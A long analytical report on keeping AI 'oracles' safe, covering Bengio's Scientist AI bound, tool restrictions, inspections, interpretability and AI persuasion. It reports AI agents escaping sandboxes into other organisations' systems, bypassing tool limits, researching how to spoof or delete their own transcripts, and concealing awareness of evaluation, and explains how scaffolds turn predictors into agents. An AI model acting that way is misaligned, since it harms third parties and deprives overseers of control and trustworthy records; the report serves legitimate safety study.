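| Learning to forecast what releasing an answer would do | Yes | The system earns its score by forecasting the effect, not by causing it |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | No | It rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them |
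| Rewards for success in long real-world tasks | No | The reward depends on what the system brings about |
| Continuous learning from the results of deployed forecasts | No | The system could improve its score by making events more predictable |
| Choosing the version with the fewest errors after release | No | A version could win by influencing events |
| Adding observed results to the data for a later training run | Yes | They enter as ordinary records |

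The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that are erased before anyone reads them, so it can't earn reward by influencing people. Scientist AI is meant to achieve the same result by fixing the training data before the system answers anyone.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder to classify. A proof checker's result does not depend on what people do with the proof, so rewarding correct proofs need not reward influence over people. But 80,000 Hours quotes Bengio as saying that developers would not use reinforcement learning at all to train the Predictor.

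Developers may find the rule on selection hard to follow. Suppose LawZero releases a Predictor, finds that its forecasts of drug trials are poor, and switches to a different design. This would be sensible engineering, but also selection based on what happened after release. One such decision would do little to favour a manipulative system, but a company that compared thousands of versions this way could bring back much of the pressure that the rule is supposed to remove.

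Bengio's team also defines consequence invariance formally. Training must treat original and relabelled futures alike whenever the relabelling leaves every probability in the prior unchanged. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at a time, and any forecast from 25% to 75% for a step to the right makes itself true. A system with the goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast 75% when the marker was to the left of that point and 25% when it was to the right. But the mirror image of this world is equally likely under the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that steered the marker towards +5 from one side would have to steer it equally towards −5 from the other. It therefore could not bring the marker to +5 from every position.

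The example also shows a gap in the definition. Zero is its own mirror image, so the Predictor could still pull the marker towards zero. The protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, and the team did not analyse this for realistic cases. A future in which LawZero buys more computing power, for instance, has no obvious mirror image. The team also acknowledged that the formal requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

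### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To estimate how likely this is, the designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is then

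P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. Randomly initialised networks can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous networks in any one band.

C_bad limits how much training can increase the fraction of networks in a band that are dangerous. If one in a billion random networks in a band is dangerous, but one in a million trained networks in the same band is, training has increased the fraction by a factor of 1,000. C_bad must be at least as large as the greatest such factor in any band at any stage of training.

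The product matters more than either number alone, as some invented values show.

| C_bad | R_shell | Upper bound on the probability | What it tells developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | One in a million | A dangerous result is very unlikely |
| 1 million | One in a billion | One in a thousand | The risk may be too high if the harm is a catastrophe |
| 1 billion | One in a billion | 1 | Nothing, since no probability can exceed 1 |

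The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The dangerous fraction after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell in every band, and so is the average over all the bands. It is harder to determine whether the two factors are small enough for real systems.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In his talk, Bengio used Go as an analogy. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper has a similar example about a chatbot that gradually harms its users' mental health. A Predictor acting as a guardrail might have to miss 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users to let this happen. If each miss had an independent 1%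 probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

According to the paper, this number is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. In a real network, the errors could easily have a common cause, because the same weights produce every answer. Suppose one network in a million in some band has an internal feature that makes it underestimate all harm from chatbots. All 10,000 errors could then occur together, and R_shell would be at least one in a million. With a C_bad of 1,000, the bound would be one in a thousand. The team acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if networks can easily vary in ways that produce the harmful errors.

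The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards the dangerous pattern. Improving accuracy does not by itself make C_bad large, because the bound compares networks with similar losses. But training is very selective, and even among networks with the same loss, it may find ones that random sampling would almost never find. If accurate forecasting tends to produce an internal planner, and some planners acquire goals, training could greatly increase the dangerous fraction without anyone rewarding it. Nobody has measured C_bad or R_shell for a realistic system, and the team says developers cannot directly compute either in practice.

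Experiments could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low. The team suggests searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would prove much less. To be 95% confident that the fraction in a band is below one in a billion, developers would have to examine about 3 billion random samples without finding a dangerous one. The samples would also be hard to obtain, because random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones.

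### Proofs and assumptions

The theorem is only one part of the case for safety. Some of the other parts have proofs, but the most important ones are assumptions.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad correctly limits the effect of training | Proof |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| Confidently wrong answers become rare as the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior | Proof, assuming that it does approach it |
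| C_bad × R_shell is small for the harms that matter | Informal arguments |
| Facts about the world help explain the data better than claims alone | Informal arguments |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor | Informal arguments and proposed tests |
| The ideal posterior would be safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumption |
| The prior and the choice of data do not favour particular outcomes | Assumption |

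*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses the ideal posterior to decide which Predictors count as dangerous, so it matters whether the ideal posterior would itself be safe. Suppose compound 417 damages the kidneys, but nothing in the data suggests this. The ideal posterior would not predict the damage, so a Predictor that also missed it would not count as dangerous, even if patients died. The bound concerns systems that depart from the best reading of the evidence, and does not guarantee that the evidence is good enough.

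Someone who doubts that C_bad is small can use a simpler result that assumes nothing about C_bad. If the Predictor came close enough to the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior were safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor would be safe too. But this result provides little information about the imperfect Predictors that developers would actually use.

### Objections and replies

A network could develop a goal even though nobody rewarded it for having one. It might then answer honestly during training and mislead people once they relied on it. Bengio's team replies that this would require a coordinated pattern of false answers, which should be rare to begin with and which training does not directly favour. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. However, this reply relies on the same two unmeasured factors as the bound. The loss penalises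 false answers in proportion to how often similar questions appear in training, so errors confined to unusual situations might add very little to it. The team therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety, which should help if developers can anticipate the situations that matter.

Another problem is getting a system to report what it has learned. Paul Christiano and two colleagues called this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A model might have learned that compound 417 is toxic but answer as a typical chemist would, because its training data contained what chemists wrote. Scientist AI is designed to avoid this by letting people ask in factual syntax whether the compound is toxic, rather than what someone would say about it. Its explanations must also be written in ordinary sentences, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities do not support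 the answer.

Bengio does not consider the problem fully solved. He argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system when it was highly confident that something was true or false. It might still answer "unknown" when it could have given a more informative answer. Most interesting questions have uncertain answers, so he proposed asking about the probability itself, for example whether the ideal posterior gives compound 417 a 10% to 20% chance of being toxic. That question has a true-or-false answer, even though nobody yet knows whether the compound is toxic. If the system could not confidently place the risk below a safe limit, people should assume the compound might be dangerous.

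That approach fails if the system's words change meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule this out. "Compound 417 works" might come to mean "chemists will report that compound 417 works", since the two agree in most of the data. The laboratory could test for this using compounds whose published results its own measurements had contradicted, keeping those measurements out of training. If the Predictor agreed with the publications on most of these compounds, the chemists would have reason to suspect that it was still imitating people. Passing the test would be less informative about subjects where people cannot measure the truth.

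The proofs about accuracy also describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, but real developers have a finite amount of both. The team proposes using wide safety margins and withholding answers when the Predictor is too uncertain. Researchers cannot use the answers it withholds, and nobody knows how often a useful Predictor would have to withhold one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, nevertheless concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

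More data may not settle questions about cause and effect. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, argues that a system cannot work out what causes what without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are available, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Scientific data also includes the results of actions people took. If chemists add a compound to randomly chosen cultures, the Predictor can learn about its effect without running the experiment itself. The Predictor would be at a greater disadvantage in fields where people have done few experiments.

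The last objection concerns performative predictions. Because the Predictor treats its published answer as an outside intervention, it can estimate what would happen if the scaffold released any given number. The scaffold then looks for a number that would stay accurate after release. For the foundation that funds an antibiotic programme according to the forecast, this would be 40%. If several numbers would stay accurate, the scaffold chooses among them by rules that people can read and audit. If none would, it can choose one with the smallest error.

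This stops the Predictor from choosing an answer for its effects, but somebody still has to make that choice. In the bank run example, a scaffold told to prefer the safest of the self-fulfilling forecasts would publish 10% and help prevent the run. Most people would probably welcome that, but the designers would be deliberately influencing the outcome. Other people could at least inspect the designers' rule and object to it, which they couldn't do with a system's hidden goals.

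### Outside the safety argument

The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses only dangers that come from the Predictor itself developing something like a goal. Several other ways in which an oracle could do harm are outside its scope:

- Misuse. Someone could deliberately use honest answers to cause harm. The guardrail might refuse the question about the toxin, but the theorem does not show that it would catch every such request.
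- Honest mistakes. The Predictor could recommend a harmful compound because it lacked data or computing power.
- Hostile inputs. An attacker could craft questions that make the guardrail err, or plant false records in the training data. Contextualisation may help, because the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote instead of treating it as a command. An attacker could still target the software that does the sorting.
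- Agents. Developers could build a scaffold that uses the Predictor to choose actions, and would need a separate safety argument for the result.
- Groups of Predictors. The theorem covers one Predictor, and leaves open whether several would remain safe when they interact.

Designers must also choose which harms to guard against, and check that individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. The basic design assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That may be false in a hospital, where a doctor who gets no answer still has to treat the patient.

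### No trained Predictor yet

LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor or any results from one. Its list of research, as of late November 2026, includes no such system, but the list is incomplete and omits the July paper. In July, LawZero (2026) said donated computing power would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November, still described the AI as something researchers were building.

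Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach is close to current designs, can reuse most of their tools and would not take a decade. The 2026 paper rules out starting the Predictor from an existing language model, presumably because that model would already have learned to imitate people. But it suggests retraining such a model on contextualised data as an experiment, to see whether its safety and reasoning improve. This would be a cheaper first test than training a large Predictor from scratch, though good results would not show that retraining had removed all of the model's earlier goals.

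Independent criticism has mostly addressed the 2025 proposal, and no detailed outside assessment of the new bound seems to have appeared. Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to AI safety against seven ways they might fail. They judged that Scientist AI avoids four of these failures, including the one where a system pretends to share its developers' goals. They thought its clearest weakness was that it would probably perform worse than a system trained in the ordinary way. They were less certain what would happen at very high capability, where agency might emerge by itself, or a system without agency might still manipulate people. They described their analysis as exploratory, and it relied on theoretical arguments because there was no trained system to examine.

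*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that training on human data would again produce a model that can play a malicious character. Contextualisation is the programme's most direct answer to this. Researchers could test it by training two small models on the same documents, one in the ordinary way and one with contextualised records, and comparing how often each repeats popular errors or recommends actions that serve its own survival. They could also check both models' predictions about compounds against new measurements. If the contextualised model did clearly better, that would support the first half of the design, but the results would be much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable Predictor would develop goals.

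## Keeping the system without means to act

Even a predictor without goals could do harm if someone connected its outputs to laboratory robots. Withholding that connection would also greatly reduce the harm that a system with hidden goals could do. Operators therefore have a reason to withhold means to act, regardless of how developers trained the model. But most of those means also improve the answers, so a laboratory that wants the best ranking of its 1,024 compounds has an incentive to grant them one at a time.

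### From a fixed file to a robot laboratory

| What the system may do | What the answers gain | Means to act it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once from fixed data | The starting point | None beyond the answer itself |
| Search the web | Results published since training | Sending requests to other people's computers |
| Run code | Exact arithmetic and simulations | Control of a computer while the program runs |
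| Order an assay (a laboratory test) | A measurement of the compound | Money, a supplier account and other people's labour |
| Steer a robot laboratory | Many rounds of measurement, each chosen in light of the last | Control of equipment, chemicals and live bacteria |

At the lowest of these levels, the chemists give the system a file of chemical structures and past results, and it returns 1,024 probabilities and stops. Based only on Lind's paper, it gives compound 417 a 14% chance of working.

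If an independent laboratory has since published the same result, a web search could find it and raise the estimate to 57%. But a search also sends a message to someone else's computer, revealing what the laboratory doing the search is interested in, and a connection that fetches pages can often submit forms too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, bypassed limits on its own page-fetching tool, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some arose during web searches and scientific analysis, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), and Anthropic decided to switch off live internet access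 in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

The laboratory can get most of the benefit without the connection. If its staff download the relevant literature every week and let the system search that copy, the system misses only the last few days of papers.

Letting the system run code can be a smaller step than letting it search, though it seems bigger. A program can do whatever its machine permits. On a sealed computer that the operators wipe after each question, a simulation of how compound 417 binds to a bacterial protein has no more effect on the outside world than the model's own arithmetic. On the laboratory's ordinary server, the same permission might let the system read colleagues' files or leave a program running after it had answered. Alternatively, people could run one simulation program on all 1,024 compounds themselves and add the results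 to the file.

An assay improves the estimate far more. Suppose it detects 95% of the compounds that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. A positive result would then raise the probability that compound 417 works from 14% to 76%, and a negative result would lower it to below 1%. But to order the test, the system needs a budget, an account, and staff at another company who will follow its instructions. Answering is hard to separate from acting here, because the same software can do either. If a chemist signs every order, the system only recommends purchases and a person makes them, but if the laboratory gives standing approval for anything under $500, the system is spending money.

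A robot laboratory removes the wait between rounds of experiments. If each test takes a night and the system picks the next experiment every morning, it completes about 30 rounds in a month, compared with four if the chemists meet weekly to choose. But the system then controls equipment that can grow bacteria and mix chemicals, including mixtures that nobody requested.

An oracle is allowed to affect the world only through its answers, which suggests a practical test of whether anything leaves the machine before a person has read it. A system can use fixed files, an offline library and code run on a sealed computer and still pass. It fails if it can search the live web, place orders automatically or pass its answers to a script that acts on them without review. This test is stricter than most people's idea of "only answering questions", since many would say that a chatbot with web search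 does only that.

### The sealed machine of 2012

*Thinking inside the box* assumed an oracle that ran on a physically bounded machine. Its operators could reset it at will, and it could read its background data but not change it. People know where a bounded machine is and can unplug it. If they reset the system after every answer, it can't carry a plan from one question to the next, and they can ask the same question again in different words to see whether the answers agree. Read-only data keeps the system from altering the records that people would use to check it.

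Companies now run many copies of a model in data centres to serve large numbers of customers at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announces that Fable is available to all users. Chat services commonly let a model search, run code and keep notes about a user between conversations.

Resetting an AI protects much less when it can store notes or run as several copies. A low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if each question is separate from the next, and stored notes let it carry information between them. Restarting one copy also doesn't affect the others or erase anything they have written elsewhere. The AI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a message board, so a fresh copy with access to it could have continued an earlier copy's work.

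The operators of a single machine could also know who was asking, which the operators of a public service often don't. An example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* shows why this matters. A defender and an attacker each choose one of two places to look for treasure. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player keeps it all; otherwise they split it. Without advice, each expects half. An oracle that tells only the defender where to look raises her expected share to three quarters, but if the attacker can read the advice too, her share falls back to half. A laboratory that admits only its own chemists can give them this kind of selective help. The operators of a service open to everyone would first have to find out who the users are and what they want.

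A laboratory could still recreate most of the 2012 arrangement by running a model on its own computers with no outside connection, clearing the model's memory after every question and storing the compound data where the model cannot change it. The laboratory would need the model's weights. Developers such as Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights, so a laboratory that wants to use one of those models has to trust someone else's data centre and software.

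### A short loop turns an oracle into an agent

The scaffold determines what happens to a model's outputs, so the restriction to answers depends on how the model is installed. Anthropic already applies this principle by selling the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for it.

Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. Suppose a programmer wants to defeat the resistant infection and has a system that only estimates probabilities. She writes a program that lists ten things the laboratory could do next, asks the system how likely a cure within five years would be after each, carries out the one with the highest probability, and repeats. Making twenty decisions this way takes 200 questions, whereas an exhaustive search would have to score 10²⁰ complete strategies. The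 program may plan badly, because it commits to each step before looking closely at the next, but it pursues a goal and acts on the world. The programmer supplies the goal, and the predictor's answers may all be honest.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* places Scientist AI's guardrail in the scaffold, so someone who writes a new scaffold can leave it out.

Anyone who holds the weights can therefore undo the restriction, and competition may give them reasons to. A customer who only buys answers can write the same loop, but the developer can notice thousands of closely related questions and close the account. The developer loses that control once someone else has a copy of the weights.

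Developers might try to make such a copy less dangerous by training the model to forget certain subjects, which is called "unlearning". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. If that holds more widely, someone with the weights might be able to recover the knowledge, so the weights would need to be kept secure even if the model seems ignorant.

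### Limits that failed in 2026

Operators who want the restriction still have to enforce it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in an outside partner's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

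Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

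Even a low rate of such behaviour adds up in a system that runs all day. Suppose an agent used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3% of its tasks. If each task carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one breach in 100 tasks would be 95%.

The systems in the 2026 incidents were all agents with tools, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well people enforce limits, but much weaker evidence about systems that only return text, since a model without tools cannot use a stolen password.

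The configuration mistake is the most worrying case for someone running an oracle, because it required no ingenuity from the model. People believed a connection was closed when it was open, and that can happen with a question-answerer's computer as easily as with an agent's. In response to the disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

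### What an inspector could check

Suppose a funder or regulator sends an inspector to confirm that the laboratory really runs an oracle.

| Item | What the inspector can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Read the scaffold and its settings, and confirm that test messages to the outside fail | Whether the settings stay the same after the visit, and whether another program acts on the answers |
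| Logs | Compare the questions and answers with a separate record of network traffic | Whether the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Memory | Look for stored notes, and ask about an earlier conversation after a reset | Whether information survives elsewhere, for example in text that users paste back in |
| Custody of weights | See where the laboratory keeps its copies and who can open them | Whether another copy exists |

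An oracle's logs are easier to check than an agent's. An agent with web access may send thousands of legitimate requests a day, and an inspector has to find the few bad ones among them. A sealed oracle should send none, so a single outgoing request shows that something is wrong.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard the agent version can be. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. The company found the missing set only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though the review relied on Claude to judge the behavior of Claude models.

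Logs can also be false. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found small-scale spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better attempts. An inspector should therefore prefer records that a separate machine makes at the network boundary, where the system has no write access. Someone also has to keep the monitoring switched on. OpenAI said its deployed monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but the monitor was not running.

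Outside evaluators often get much less than such an inspection would need. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic gave METR ten business days to query the model and read its visible reasoning. Anthropic also shared scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and gave one interview. It could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) similarly relied on access to the model and some information from the company.

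METR was assessing how well these models do AI research, and querying a model is a sensible way to do that. Querying would reveal little about whether an installation is an oracle, because a model can give the same answers whether or not a script uses them to place orders. An inspector has to visit the installation to check. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved.

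Inspectors making an unannounced visit can catch a laboratory that has secretly connected its oracle to a supplier. They are much less likely to find a second copy of the weights, which could be on a computer in another country. They can reasonably certify what one installation could do that day, but not that nobody is running the same model as an agent elsewhere.

### Reading the network instead of asking it

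Under the strictest version of the restriction, the system gives no answers at all. Hubinger's 2020 overview of safety proposals calls this "microscope AI". Developers train a network to predict data and use transparency tools to check that it is not planning or pursuing anything. They then use the same tools to work out what the network has learned, and people apply that knowledge themselves.

The chemists would train a network on their past results but never ask it to rank the 1,024 compounds. They might find that one part of the network responds to a particular ring of atoms and raises the predicted chance of success, and that the ring fits an enzyme the bacterium needs. They would then choose compounds with that ring. Because the system never writes messages to anyone, it has no chance to make them persuasive. The chemists would also get an explanation, which a list of probabilities doesn't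 provide.

This requires people to understand a large part of what goes on inside the network, and leading teams have moved away from attempting that. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described how Anthropic's interpretability researchers had shifted from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and practical tools had become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

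Neither change of plan proves that microscope AI is impossible, and some researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. An early image network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, the chemists would need to know how thousands of neurons combine to produce a prediction about compound 417, not just what each one responds to.

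Translating a network's internal activity into text has worked better, and Lindsey reported that Anthropic bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list matches the original.

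In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which would be very useful to an inspector. But using the method to learn chemistry gives up part of what microscope AI was meant to achieve, because the chemists would again be reading sentences written by a language model. Its training rewards descriptions that let the other copy rebuild the numbers, whether or not they are accurate about compound 417, so the chemists would still have to grow the bacterium and test it.

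## Acting on the answers: human error, reliance and misuse

An oracle without network access or laboratory robots still affects the world through the people who read its answers. It could persuade chemists who use it to develop a compound that does not work, or they could stop testing its recommendations because it is usually right. A reader could use a correct answer to breed a more dangerous bacterium. The company that owns the oracle could keep the best answers for itself and gain power over everyone else.

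Greater accuracy helps with some of these failures and makes others worse.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect of a more accurate oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A reader accepts a false or slanted answer | Fewer false answers to accept |
| Reliance | A reader stops checking | Fewer errors, but less reason to look for them |
| Misuse | A reader does harm with a correct answer | More correct answers that could do harm |
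| Concentrated power | The owner gains an advantage over everyone else | A larger advantage |

### How an AI changes a reader's mind

An oracle with an incentive to steer its readers would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

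The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

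The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its average reply had 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater's had 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

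Facts can persuade even when nobody has told the AI to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the AI could offer facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it had the instruction. Without facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. An honest oracle will therefore change its readers' minds whenever it explains itself well, as it should, but a false explanation can change minds in the same way.

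An oracle's users always know that they are dealing with a machine, which may also make them less likely to resist its answers. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies considered an AI's position fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

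### Open and covert persuasion

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had much less effect than one openly persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

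Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. The covert chatbot may have made far fewer arguments, because it had to wait for its user to mention the policy, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Timing could also have contributed if participants gave their opinions soon after the open conversation, because persuasive effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

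Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model shifts people's opinions when it has no instruction to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue for a position, but no detectable effect when the same model simply provided information. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations shifted opinions even without persuasive instructions.

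Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is easier for an AI to be persuasive than to get people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that models are as persuasive outside experiments as they are in them.

This is less reassuring about oracles than about political chatbots. A chemist who asks why compound 417 should work has already given the oracle her attention on the subject where it might mislead her, so her situation is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. Unlike the participants, she can test what the oracle tells her about a compound, so persuasion is a bigger danger when she asks for a research strategy, which is harder to test.

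Developers can reduce the danger by restricting what the system may claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Models that were free to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. This restriction works if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones and follows the instruction, so it protects people more from a dishonest operator than from a dishonest model.

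Disclosure has a similar limit, because a laboratory cannot warn its chemists about a goal that the oracle acquired in training and nobody has found. It can show them the oracle's instructions, which may help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's exact persuasive instructions before they talked to it reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, while a simple label did little.

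A limit on length doesn't depend on the system's honesty. The chemists could ask for a probability and three reasons, each with a source they can look up. The limit probably has to be strict. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief cut the AI's text from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, but the AI still made about 18 claims and was not detectably less persuasive.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

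People may stop checking an oracle's answers because it has become more accurate, even if no one persuades them to. Suppose chemists need a day to test a recommendation, the test catches every error, and catching one saves 50 days of wasted development. Testing then saves time on average if more than one recommendation in 50 is wrong. If the oracle errs 5% of the time, skipping the test wastes an average of 2.5 days, so the chemists test everything. If the error rate falls to 1%, skipping the test wastes an average of only half a day, which is less than the test takes, so they have a good reason to stop.

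The laboratory now works faster, but the number of errors that reach development has risen from none to 10 per 1,000 recommendations. The extra speed may justify that increase if the errors are ordinary mistakes. But this reasoning assumes that future errors will be as common and as serious as past ones, and an oracle that answered honestly until an especially important question would have the same record up to that point.

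People may not notice how much judgement they have handed over to an AI. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They distinguished requests that hand over a judgement, such as asking the model to decide, from requests for help in making one, such as asking for possible approaches. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, the first kind became more common between 2023 and 2026. It was also more common among younger users than older ones.

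The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and found a similar trend. The donors underestimated how often they used AI this way, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw a report on their use. In a separate analysis of 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people, models biased towards a particular perspective led users to hand over more judgements.

Cheng and colleagues excluded factual questions, so their results provide little direct evidence of how often scientists check answers. A chemist can still make the same change without noticing. She may first ask what could go wrong with compound 417 and later ask whether to develop it.

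In a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of their tasks. Novices with AI placed their first orders sooner than those with only the internet, but asked for the correct materials about equally often. The novices could hardly have recognised many of the mistakes. Experienced chemists would presumably do better, but they would be in much the same position as the novices if the oracle knew far more chemistry than they did.

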